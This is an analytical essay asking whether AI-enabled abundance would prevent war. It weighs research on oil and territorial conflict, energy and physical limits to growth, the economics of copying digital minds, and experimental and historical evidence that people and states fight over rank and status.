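Modern states rarely fight over grain, so oil is the obvious resource to examine in present-day wars. *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner, 2015) predicts where wars over oil should happen and tests that prediction. The prediction rests on the fact that a war may move a border. If a country's oil lies just behind its border, its neighbour has a strong reason to attack, because a small advance could capture the oil. If the oil lies far inland, the neighbour would have to conquer much of the country to reach it. If both countries have oil close to the border, each has less reason to attack, because it could lose its own oil as well as gain the other's.

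They measured the distance from oil fields to borders for pairs of countries since the Second World War. When only one country had oil and it was very near the border, armed conflict was more than three times as likely as between countries with no oil. When the oil was very far from the border, conflict was not significantly more likely than with no oil at all. This is better evidence than a simple link between oil and conflict, because countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways, and few of those differences would depend on how far the wells are from the border.

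Emily Meierding seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020). She examined a century of armed disputes in places that had oil or were thought to have it, and found no clear case of a state starting a war to seize oil fields and keep them. Some famous "oil wars", such as the one between Bolivia and Paraguay over the Chaco in the 1930s, had other causes. Many other cases were minor clashes that both sides kept from escalating.

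Meierding's explanation is that stolen oil is worth much less than it looks, and that buying oil costs less than seizing it. The invasion may wreck the wells, and the local population may sabotage whatever survives. Other countries may punish the conqueror or refuse to buy from it. Oil companies hesitate to invest in fields that the conqueror may soon have to give back.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Most of the conflicts that Caselli, Morelli and Rohner counted were short of full-scale war, and Meierding agrees that states skirmish over oil. So oil near a border may well make shots across it more likely without making a war of conquest likely. That is also what the bargaining model would lead one to expect. (Civil wars are a separate matter, and there the prices of oil and other commodities do affect how much people fight.)

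Meierding and Lebow disagree about why Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Lebow called material interest "undoubtedly a major reason" for the invasion. Meierding argues that Saddam Hussein acted mainly because he believed the United States was trying to bring him down, and that he saw Kuwait's oil as a way to survive. If she is right, Iraq fought the best-known oil war of modern times partly for safety.

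Japan's attack on the United States and the European colonies in Asia in December 1941 is harder still to classify. Japan had almost no oil of its own, and after the United States organized an embargo, its leaders grew desperate and many thought they had to fight before it was too late. Lebow counts this as a war for security, though one could reasonably argue that Japan would have had nothing to fear from an embargo if it had unlimited energy of its own. But the embargo was a response to Japan's invasion of China, which Lebow attributes to a drive for dominance in Asia. Plentiful oil might have prevented the attack on Pearl Harbor, but it would also have made the war in China easier to continue.

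### Angell and the economics of conquest

People have claimed for more than a century that economic progress has made war pointless. The best-known version is *The Great Illusion* (1910) by the British journalist Norman Angell. He argued that a modern country's wealth consists of credit and commerce, which a conqueror can't carry away. If a victorious army confiscated property, it would destroy the trust that made the property valuable, and the victor's banks would suffer because they had lent money to the loser. If it respected property, the land would still belong to its existing owners. Germany had annexed Alsace and Lorraine from France in 1871, and Angell pointed out that no ordinary German had become richer as a result.

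He cited evidence from the bond market. If military power protected wealth, investors should have preferred to lend to powerful states. Instead, Belgian government bonds that paid 3% interest sold for 96, while equivalent German bonds sold for 82. Norway's bonds sold for more than Russia's. Lenders apparently thought their money was safer with small countries that could hardly defend themselves.

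Four years later, Europe went to war. Angell had said only that nobody would profit from a war, and he wrote the book because he feared that governments believed otherwise. Many people have since misremembered him as saying that war couldn't happen. He was right about profit, but the war also showed that a war can take place even when it is ruinous for everyone. In Lebow's account of the decision, which doesn't mention bond prices, the Austrian emperor and his generals treated the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand as a challenge to their honour, and the German Kaiser thought of himself as the emperor's second in a duel.

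Angell argued that taking goods by force is unprofitable, which can be true even when goods are scarce and arguably was already true in 1910. If leaders went to war when they had little to gain from conquest, reducing that gain further would not necessarily have stopped them.

Erik Gartzke tested the idea statistically in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), examining which pairs of countries got into armed disputes between 1950 and 1992. He argued that as economies develop, they come to depend on skills and capital, so a neighbour's land is worth less and becomes more expensive to occupy. He also expected countries with open financial markets to bargain better. A government that makes threats scares off investors, and because losing investment hurts its own economy, rivals have a reason to take the threats seriously. That would ease the problem of bluffing that Fearon described.

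Gartzke found that richer neighbours fought less. But wealth had the opposite effect on countries far apart, because a rich country can afford to send ships and aircraft around the world. A poor country may want to fight a distant enemy but be unable to reach it. If AI makes every country rich, more of them will probably be able to fight distant enemies.

Gartzke's most controversial result was that democracy no longer seemed to make countries more peaceful once he accounted for economic development and open markets. Allan Dafoe re-examined the analysis in 2011 and found that this result did not hold up, partly because of how Gartzke had handled missing data. The argument about markets may still hold, but cause and effect are hard to separate because peace also helps countries trade and grow rich. Many of the rich neighbours in the data were also Western European countries allied against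 the Soviet Union.

### Gavin's claim that the world has tamed scarcity

The historian Francis Gavin thinks much of the change optimists expect from AI has already happened. In an essay for the Australian Financial Review, *How our era of plenty could lead to human extinction* (2024), he argued that scarcity was a main cause of past total wars and that humanity has largely overcome it. He named five changes. Birth rates in developed countries fell, so governments had less need for extra territory. Farms and factories became far more productive. Knowledge spread. Better national and international institutions prevented great depressions and made people more secure. Nuclear weapons made wars of conquest between great powers far too dangerous.

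Gavin uses "scarcity" broadly, to include a lack of information and security as well as resources. That makes his history more plausible but less useful to the argument from abundance. Nuclear weapons are unrelated to abundance, and they alone could account for much of the peace between great powers since 1945. All five changes happened over roughly the same period, so nobody can tell from the timing which of them caused the peace.

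Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the obvious difficulty, and Gavin calls it "the exception that proves the rule". He argues that in 1900 it made some sense to want the Donbas, the eastern Ukrainian region that much of the war has been fought over, for its coal and wheat. Today food and fuel are cheap and occupied populations are hard to control, so even a successful conquest would not have made Russia much stronger. In his view, Russian leaders acted on outdated assumptions, and he warns that leaders and institutions can take decades to notice that the world has changed.

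A theory that treats the wars it does not predict as mistakes is hard to refute. But if Gavin is right about Russia, a century of growing plenty did not stop a government from starting the deadliest war in the world, because plenty affects leaders' decisions only through their beliefs about it. Angell had run into the same problem. If AI produced abundance within ten years, as Musk expects, leaders would have even less time to change their beliefs.

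Gavin also acknowledges that states have reasons for war besides plunder and empire. He distinguishes conquest from irredentism, the wish to recover territory that a state believes it has unfairly lost. He lists Kashmir, the Korean Peninsula, the Middle East and the Taiwan Strait among the world's most dangerous places, and says that states there are often willing to fight for land they consider naturally theirs. He does not suggest that wealth has weakened these claims.

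Johnson and Toft looked at some of the same trends ten years earlier and made a gloomier forecast. They agreed that conquest had become more expensive since 1945, but they expected territorial conflict to grow in importance as populations rose and resources declined. Gavin's point about falling birth rates counts against the population half of that forecast. Whether resources decline depends partly on technology that neither side could foresee.

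### Small seizures and the conflicts of 2025

States kept trying to take land after 1945, although they should have stopped if plenty had removed the motive. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, collected more complete data and found that attempts to conquer whole countries have become rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than earlier researchers had realized. Many scholars had thought that a norm against changing borders by force had nearly ended conquest.

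The way states take territory changed after 1945. Before then, a state often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now it more often seizes a small area quickly and hopes the other side will accept the loss, a tactic known as a fait accompli. States have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where a seizure is less likely to provoke a war. In 1999, for example, Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts near Kargil, in Kashmir, that Indian soldiers had left empty for the winter. The posts were on ridges where hardly anything grows, but India fought to get them back, and hundreds of soldiers died.

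Altman concluded that states have become more reluctant to risk war but not much more reluctant to take land. That fits badly with the idea that wealth has made land unattractive, and an unpopulated ridge never had much economic value. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, describes a similar change, in which conquests, peace treaties and declarations of war have declined or disappeared but wars continue, often as faits accomplis whose results other countries refuse to recognize.

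There were 65 armed conflicts in 2025, the most on record, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which has tracked armed conflict since 1946, counts a conflict if it involves at least one government and kills at least 25 people in battle in a year. Eight of the 65 were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Thirteen were wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year. Organized violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, puts the total at more than 255,000 using the same program's data.

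The average person's income has roughly quadrupled since 1950, so these records are not what we would expect if wealth simply brought peace. They do exaggerate the problem a little, because the world has about three times as many independent states as in 1946, and therefore many more governments that could be involved in a conflict. Counting conflicts also gives a border clash the same weight as a world war, and the great powers have not fought each other directly on a large scale since Korea.

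Geography gives the theory mixed support. Africa was the continent most affected by conflicts involving states, and Europe was the least affected of the five regions DW listed. This is roughly what we would expect if poverty causes war. But Uppsala University attributed about 94,700 battle deaths, roughly 62% of the world's total, to the war between Russia and Ukraine. Neither country is among the world's poorest, and Russia has more land than any other country and enormous reserves of oil and gas.

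The Uppsala researchers class each of these conflicts as a dispute over territory, government or both. They have no category for scarce goods, so we can't tell from their totals how many conflicts abundance would have prevented. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) blamed the rise in fighting between states on geopolitical rivalry, border disputes and regional escalation. Its list for 2025 includes India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and several clashes involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. None of these conflicts is mainly over a scarce good. Water did become part of the crisis between India and Pakistan when India suspended the treaty that divides the rivers of the Indus basin, but India did this to put pressure on Pakistan in response to a terrorist attack in Kashmir.

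Lebow did not foresee this either. In 2010 he expected war involving great and rising powers to decline steeply, because states would now lose standing by attacking others. He thought that people in 2030 might look back on the Iraq war of 2003 as the moment when this became clear. By 2025, Russia, India and the United States had all taken part in new conflicts with other states. His explanation of past wars could be right even though his forecast looks wrong, since leaders may have kept believing that force earns respect. Experiments on status offer some evidence that the desire for rank is hard to satisfy.

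Lebow's figures can still give a rough upper limit on how many wars abundance might have prevented. If it had prevented all 8 wars for wealth and, more generously, all 19 for security, on the theory that nobody fears a neighbour who has plenty, the total would be at most 26 of the 94 wars, or 28%, because Lebow counted the American-led war against Iraq over Kuwait in both groups. In about seven of the security wars, the attacker also wanted standing, a motive abundance would not have removed. Excluding those wars lowers the limit to close to a fifth.

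One could use Holsti's figures for territory to attribute as many as two-thirds of eighteenth-century wars and about a quarter of wars after 1945 to scarcity, but only by assuming that states wanted land purely for what it produced. The share may have been higher for the hunter-gatherers of California than for any modern state. Scarcity has been only one of several causes of war by any reasonable count.

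## Whether AI could remove the limits on resources

Ending scarcity would still prevent some wars, if AI could do it. The second premise of the argument from abundance is that AI could remove the limits on the goods people fight over. For water, metals and manufactured goods, this looks plausible within a few decades of AI learning to do most human work. But nobody can make more of a particular piece of land, and there will be enough energy and matter only if demand for them eventually stops growing.

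### Machines that build machines

A factory owner can buy more machines but can't manufacture more workers. If robots could do the work, the economy could build its own workforce. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast such an economy could grow.

The estimate starts from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy ore, electricity and machining. Binder replaced human workers with robots and computer chips, then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow while still supplying one another. Output doubled in about a year, or somewhat under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest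 replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would also be useless without people to staff them.

Robots would also pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would recover its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

All this assumes AI that can do any cognitive work a human can, and can therefore also operate machinery. Binder's estimate is cautious in that it assumes no new inventions. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, also expect robot factories to copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. They think AI could raise output tenfold within a few years even before that, just by directing human workers. With nanotechnology, they expect the amount of physical labour eventually to double in days. That last forecast depends on machines nobody has built, so it is much more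 speculative than Binder's, which is based on what real factories bought in 2017.

Abundance would arrive gradually. Binder calculates that the world would need more than ten times today's physical output to give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. That is between three and four doublings, and the first would take several years because the world would start with so few robots. In the meantime, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell.

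Minerals would probably not hold this growth back. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its costs would do little harm. Binder expects only cheap oil to run out, and an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would still double about every two years. If that is right, the economy would not need Hassabis's asteroid mines for a long time.

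### Cheap energy and water

Hassabis's route to abundance starts with energy, and enough energy could provide all the fresh water people use. People take about 4,000 cubic kilometres a year from rivers, lakes and wells. Desalinating that much sea water would take about 14,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, at roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre in a modern plant. That is nearly half of the electricity the world now generates, but only about 8% of its total energy use. Binder expects an automated economy to double its electricity generation in about four years, and the added electricity would be more than enough.

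Getting desalinated water inland is harder. Lifting a cubic metre of water by one kilometre takes at least 2.7 kilowatt-hours, nearly as much as desalinating it. A landlocked country would also need a pipeline across a neighbour's territory, which the neighbour could close. Cheap energy could end Egypt's dependence on the Nile, but Uzbekistan, which now depends on rivers that rise in other countries, would instead depend on pipelines that cross them.

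Fusion would not lack fuel either, since it can run on deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in sea water. By the figures in Nachtrieb and Smith's *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), the oceans hold enough to supply the world's energy at today's rate of use for 25 billion years, longer than the Sun will last.

### Chips, electricity and building sites

So far, AI has made some things scarcer, including advanced chips. A chip training one company's model can't train another's at the same time. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and China claims Taiwan as its territory. Amodei's plan to keep such chips from adversaries depends on their being scarce.

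AI also competes with other users for electricity. Nachtrieb and Smith attribute 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2024 to AI, although that matches the International Energy Agency's estimate for all data centres. They report that this demand grew by about 15% a year over the preceding five years, against about 3% for electricity as a whole. If that growth continued, they say, AI would use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. That date is right only if all other use stays flat, and if other use grew by 2% a year, AI would catch up in about 2056. Growth of 15% a year for three decades would be extraordinary, and they acknowledge that expensive electricity or more efficient computing could slow it.

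A data centre also needs a site with a strong grid connection and often a good deal of cooling water. Companies are now looking for sites in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and there is no local grid to strain. In early 2026, SpaceX applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. (Smith works for Blue Origin, a rival rocket company that could also profit from moving industry into space.)

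Governments can make even software scarce. Binder notes that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The controls limited the supply of a product that costs almost nothing to copy compared with building the chips to run it.

These shortages may be temporary, because an automated economy could build more chips and power stations. Chips and robots make up only a small part of output in Binder's model. But for years before that economy existed, countries would have reason to compete for the parts needed to build it.

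### Land, energy and heat

AI could make land less scarce in some ways. Cheap water would make deserts farmable, and cheap construction would allow more homes on each hectare. But more land elsewhere is no substitute if a state wants a particular place for its location, as with Taiwan, or its history, as with Jerusalem.

Health differs from land, though sceptics about a "post-scarcity" world sometimes list both among the things that will always be scarce. One person's cure need not use up another's, and the cost of keeping someone well should be fairly steady, whereas the amount of land or energy a person or state could want has no natural limit.

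Energy is finite too, although the supply is enormous. Humanity uses about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts and the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 19 trillion times as much. If use grows by a fraction g each year, the number of years until it equals the Sun's whole output is

t = ln(1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup>) / ln(1 + g).

The numerator is 30.6. If use grows 2% a year, the denominator is 0.0198 and use reaches the limit in about 1,500 years. If use doubles every year, the denominator is 0.693 and use reaches the limit in 44 years. The same method gives the dates for some nearer limits.

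| Limit | Growth of 2% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by about 12 °C | 350 years | 10 years |
| Use equals all the sunlight reaching the Earth | 460 years | 13 years |
| The oceans' deuterium runs out | 1,000 years | 34 years |
| Use equals the Sun's whole output | 1,500 years | 44 years |

A supply of deuterium that would last 25 billion years at a constant rate of use would last only about 1,000 years if use grew by 2% a year. Finding twice as much would add only about 35 years, because use would double in that time.

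The first row follows from a formula in Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024). Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Averaged over the Earth's surface, this heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, far less than the 2.7 watts of warming from greenhouse gases. After ten doublings of energy use, it would be about 41 watts. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre from the Sun, so it would have to radiate about 17% more heat. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the Earth's temperature would have to rise by only about 4%, measured from absolute zero, or roughly 12 °C. Balbi and Lingam conclude that even 1% annual growth in energy use would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

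Solar panels add less heat than fusion because they mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. The problem is therefore worst for fusion, the first energy source Hassabis named. Even if every country had free fusion fuel, each country's power stations would still heat the others. Beyond a certain point, one country's energy use would again limit another's, and countries would have to agree on how much heat each could release or move their industry off the planet.

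None of this is a forecast. The average American uses less energy than in the 1970s, even though incomes have more than doubled, so people can grow richer without using ever more energy. These limits would matter only if some person, state or AI system always wanted more.

### The reachable universe

Growth could continue for a while after humanity had used all the Sun's energy, if people or machines reached other stars. But the speed of light would soon end steady growth. If energy use grows by 2% a year and stars are spread evenly, the volume of space that supplies the energy must also grow by 2% a year, so its radius must grow by about two-thirds of 1%. When the radius reaches 150 light-years, that growth amounts to one light-year per year, so the frontier has to move at the speed of light. On Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, this would happen in about 2,100 years. The Milky Way is about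 100,000 light-years across, so nearly all of it would still be out of reach.

Slower growth could last longer, but the total is also limited. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated how much of the universe anyone starting from the Earth could ever affect. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. This boundary, called the event horizon, contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can currently observe. Ships that averaged a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a tenth of the distance and therefore a thousandth of the matter.

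This limit depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) says that an event horizon exists only under that condition. Ord assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant, but acknowledges that this could be wrong.

The reachable galaxies are finite, but they contain at least 10<sup>21</sup> stars, more than 100 billion for each person alive today. Anyone with ordinary wants would probably have little reason to fight for more.

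The expansion of the universe puts about three galaxies out of reach each year, but that is only one part in five billion of the reachable volume. A state that waited a century would lose almost nothing to expansion, so the main reason to hurry would be that a rival might claim the galaxies first.

### Copying digital minds

Each person's share would be 100 billion stars only if the number of people stayed roughly the same. The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until food runs short. Birth rates have since fallen in rich countries, and human families can't grow very fast. But if computer programs could think and work like people, their numbers could grow much faster, because copying one might take only seconds.

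*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), citing earlier work by the economist Robin Hanson, describes how copying could then lower wages. Each copy needs hardware and electricity, but as long as it earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another. The new copies compete for the same work and drive wages down to about the cost of running a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on.

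Faster growth in output would not help if the number of minds grew faster still. Suppose output doubled every year and the number of minds doubled every month. After one year there would be twice as much output and 4,096 times as many minds, so the average share would be 1/2,048 of what it was. In practice the copies could not outnumber the chips available to run them, but this limit would not prevent scarcity if, as the objection holds, copying stops only when each mind has barely enough to keep running.

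*Superintelligence 18*, a discussion of Bostrom's earlier book, argues that humans who own capital would do quite well despite falling wages if they kept most of their property and their population didn't grow too much. Keeping that property could be difficult. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds had equal votes, their majority could change property laws. A basic income paid equally to every mind would soon fall below what a human needs to survive.

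Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting copying. Anyone who wanted to create a digital mind might have to post a bond large enough to support it, or get a permit under a quota. Someone who made copies of themselves might have to share one vote with all of them. Shulman and Bostrom argue that we would accept similar rules for humans if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

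Such limits could work, but they would require extensive enforcement. Inspectors would have to know how many minds were running in every large data centre, including military ones. The limits would also have to cover every country with enough chips to run many digital minds, since a state that allowed unlimited copying could gain a huge workforce and perhaps an army. Binder similarly argues that a country that refused to join a ban on robots would soon be much richer than the rest. The rules would then have to outlast their makers by generations, even though the digital minds might greatly outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to keep the arrangement, but they are unsure whether it is fair to design minds to consent.

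Even if resources stayed limited, humans would need only a tiny share of them. Shulman and Bostrom consider a split in which digital minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. A 0.01% share of the Sun's output would be nearly two billion times humanity's current energy use. Most people could live very well on that, so the difficulty is getting both sides to keep the agreement.

### Whether expansion into space would bring war

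The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space would make war more likely. According to Fenwick (2022) in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney expects distant settlements to be impossible to govern together. As their inhabitants adapted to different environments, their bodies and values would diverge, making them more likely to fight. The Earth would be especially vulnerable, because its strong gravity makes it easier to attack from space than to defend. Anyone who learned to push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Deudney concludes that humanity should stay on Earth for at least a few centuries.

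The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* replies that the energy and materials in space would tend to make wars over resources obsolete. It also argues that asteroids make poor weapons. Delaying or advancing an asteroid by a few minutes is enough to make it miss the Earth, while hitting the Earth requires great precision, often years in advance. Other people could see it coming and deflect it. An attacker would do better with nuclear warheads, which are smaller and easier to hide.

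The reply is fairly convincing about asteroids, although it admits that if a mining industry routinely moved them, aiming them would someday become practical. It is less convincing about war in general. In Deudney's scenario, settlers fight largely because they have grown apart and fear one another, and more metal would not change that. The article itself says it is impossible to know whether settling space would make war more or less likely.

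Deudney's case has gaps too. Fenwick notes that Deudney says little about advanced AI or digital minds and doesn't adequately address how much coercion it would take to keep everyone on Earth. The settlements Deudney fears are also probably far in the future.

Space mining could begin much sooner, but Perkovich (2022), in *Review of Dark Skies*, sees little reason to expect it to reduce inequality, given the record of the countries and individuals leading the effort. Few places in space will be useful at first. The United States and China both plan bases near the Moon's south pole, where some dark craters hold ice and a few nearby ridges get sunlight almost all the time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory on the Moon, but governments still disagree about who may mine there.

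## Rank and status

In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to be first to the Moon, though neither expected to find minerals worth bringing home. Only one of them could have been first, even if both had owned a thousand rockets.

Higher output cannot raise everyone's rank, so abundance would not end war if people will fight over rank. Lebow's count of motives for war suggests that people have often fought over it, but the count depends on one scholar's reading of the historical record. Experiments on individuals and other research on states provide separate evidence.

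### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), a book about why economic growth disappoints people. Growth lets more families buy a washing machine, but it can't let every family live at the edge of the city beside open country, because each new suburb cuts the previous one off from the fields.

Hirsch never clearly defined "positional good". Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that he meant scarce goods whose supply can't grow, or can barely grow, for at least some years without a loss of quality. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, land for holiday homes and jobs at the top of an organization. People get such goods by outranking others in something else, usually money or qualifications. If an employer has three senior posts to fill, the three best-qualified applicants get them, even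 if every applicant earns another degree. Many later writers use the term more narrowly, for a good whose value depends on having more of it, or a higher place, than others.

Hirsch's examples lump together wants that abundance would affect very differently. Someone may want a house by the sea because they enjoy the sea. Nobody can make much new coastline, but the owner would lose nothing if other people had equally good views elsewhere, so fast transport and artificial lagoons might do much to satisfy everyone.

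People want other things for display. Alfano and Maffettone (2025), in *A world without work?*, give the example of a Prada trainer that sells for €870 and differs from much cheaper shoes only in its logo. A factory could make a pair for everyone, but owning them would then no longer impress people.

Rank, unlike goods, cannot be manufactured. If every state became ten times richer, their order would stay the same. In his chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch concluded that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction or leadership.

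Hirsch called competition for positional goods a zero-sum game. Tyssedal considers this only roughly right, since builders can often fit a few more houses into a pleasant suburb. Hirsch also stressed that the competition tends to be wasteful. If every applicant for three posts studies for two extra years, the same people get the posts and everyone has lost two years. They would all have been better off agreeing on the result beforehand, as Fearon said of states that go to war.

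### Choosing to be ahead

In *Is More Always Better?*, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between imaginary worlds. In one choice, they could earn $50,000 a year while everyone else earned $25,000, or $100,000 while everyone else earned $200,000, with prices the same either way. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% preferred to be ahead, even though this would halve their income. Respondents cared a great deal about being more attractive than others, and least about having longer holidays.

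*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany similar questions but also let them answer that they had no preference. For income, they could choose to receive €3,000 a month while others received €2,000, or €4,000 while others received €6,000. Only 32.8% chose to be ahead, even though it would have cost them a quarter of their income instead of half. The no-preference option probably explains part of the difference, and sampling the general population may explain some of the rest. Even fewer chose to be ahead on leisure (25.3%) and debt (16.4%). A child's IQ was the only item on which more people chose a relative advantage than an absolute one.

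People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the relative advantage in income, so the question seems to measure a concern for rank. People satisfied with their household income were also somewhat more likely to choose it, but this result was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for several other attitudes. If this second result holds up, abundance might make people care more about rank, because they would have less use for extra money.

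*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers to such surveys depend on the survey's design and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show more interest in real income. For example, millions of people have moved to countries where they earn more but rank lower. Respondents may also doubt that prices would stay the same. If everyone else earned twice as much as they did, they might expect others to outbid them for a house, and so choose $50,000 because they want the house rather than the rank.

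### Widening the gap between groups

The psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes to make people favour their own group. For *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), he and his colleagues divided schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds. According to Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*, one experiment used 48 boys aged 14 and 15 from a school in Bristol. The researchers showed the boys paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and told them they would be grouped by their preferences, but actually assigned them at random.

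Each boy then divided money between other boys, knowing only which group each belonged to. He could not give any to himself. He had to choose from a fixed list of pairs, with points standing for money. One list included these options:

| Boy in own group | Boy in other group | Own group's lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | +6 | 8 |
| 12 | 11 | +1 | 23 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |

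A boy who only wanted his own group to earn as much as possible would choose 19 points for his group and 25 for the other. If he chose 7 and 1 instead, he gave up 12 of his group's points to put it 6 ahead.

Tajfel and colleagues found that the total payout had no significant effect on how the boys divided the money. The boys tried to earn more for their own group, but the clearest influence on their choices was the wish to make the difference between the groups as large as possible, even when their own group got less money as a result. They also cared about fairness, so they did not always maximize the difference.

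Psychologists have repeated such experiments many times, and FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, an open-science teaching resource, cites a 2017 meta-analysis covering more than four decades of them. The dispute now is about the explanation. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, left out the groups and still found that people divided money unequally. Ramsey's slides *Group bias and discrimination* describe one comparison in which 238 people in Britain did the usual task after a random coin result and another 238 did it without any mention of groups, with a similar pattern in both.

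This replicates the behaviour but challenges Tajfel's explanation of it. He thought people identify with their group and want it to be superior, but they may instead favour individuals who have something in common with them. Either way, a boy who takes 7 points for his side when he could have had 19 must care about the gap between the two sides.

It is less clear how much the experiments show about loyalty to a country. *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real- and minimal-group biases* (2024) sets out a plan to recruit more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations and compare favouritism towards arbitrary groups with favouritism towards cousins and compatriots. That comparison would be more relevant to war, since wars are not fought between arbitrary groups like those in the experiments.

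### Paying to win nothing

Economists study rivalry with contest models, in which people spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize. Sheremeta (2010), in *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests*, tested such a model on 84 students at Purdue University. In each round, groups of four competed for a prize of 120 experimental francs, worth $2. Each student received 120 francs and could spend any of it on lottery tickets at one franc each. A computer drew the winning ticket, and nobody got a refund.

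If n players each value the prize at V and care only about money, each should spend

e = V(n − 1) / n².

For four players and a prize of 120 francs, that is 22.5 francs each. The students spent an average of 34.1, so each group spent about 136 francs in total, more than the prize.

At the end of the session, Sheremeta ran the contest once more with a prize of zero. About 58% of the students spent nothing. The other 42% spent money even though there was none to win, and about 12% of all the students spent more than 30 francs, or 50 cents. The average was 11.8 francs. According to the formula, people would spend that much if winning itself were worth about 63 francs to them. If we add those 63 francs to the prize of 120, the formula predicts that students would spend 34.3 francs in the ordinary contest, almost exactly what they spent.

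The formula fits contests between two people less well. In a separate session with 12 students, pairs competed for the same prize and spent 33.5 francs each. The formula predicts 30 if they cared only about money and 45.7 if winning was worth an extra 63. To match their actual spending, winning would have to be worth only an extra 14. Perhaps people enjoy beating three rivals much more than beating one, or a single small session may be unreliable.

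The students may also have spent money because they had just received it for free, or because some of them misunderstood the game. But they had already played 60 rounds by the time the prize was zero. Those who spent more then also tended to spend more when there was a prize, even after Sheremeta controlled for how well they had understood the rules.

### From the laboratory to war

None of these experiments is much like a war. Nobody could get hurt, and someone who pays 50 cents for the pleasure of winning might not pay $500, let alone risk losing a city. A state is also made up of ministers, generals and voters, who may disagree about what rank is worth. The experiments are good evidence that many people want to be ahead even when it brings them nothing else, but very weak evidence of how much people would sacrifice for it.

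One of Sheremeta's results may nevertheless apply to politics. In another version of the contest, students had to beat one opponent in a first round before they could compete for the prize. The finalists spent 47.2 francs each in the final, where the formula predicts 30. When a computer chose the first-round bids, so that keen students were no more likely to get through, the finalists spent 35.3. The first round had apparently selected people who especially liked winning. Political leaders have usually beaten many rivals, so they may care more about winning than the citizens they govern do. That would give them the kind of bias towards war that Jackson and Morelli described.

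In experiments for *Fighting for Status* (2017), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon compared members of the public with political and military leaders attending a programme at Harvard. Participants who feared losing status were more willing to keep putting money into a failing investment, although this effect was less pronounced among people with power. Governments that have lost thousands of soldiers in a failing war face a similar temptation, with far more at stake.

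### Status among states

Renshon also studied the status of states over the past two centuries. He measured a state's status by which countries sent it diplomats, and gave more weight to diplomats from high-status countries. He then compared each state's status with its material power, relative to a community of its peers. A state that ranked higher in power than in status had what he called a status deficit.

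States with larger status deficits were more likely to start armed disputes and wars. Those that won tended to gain status, so fighting for it was not irrational. One of Renshon's case studies is Germany before the First World War, whose leaders believed that other powers were denying it the status its strength warranted.

Diplomatic missions are an imperfect measure of respect, because governments also open embassies to help their exporters. Since the deficit depends partly on material power, strong states are more likely to have one. They also have more means to fight, and statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of the deficit from that of power. Still, Renshon reached a conclusion similar to Lebow's without having to judge each leader's motives.

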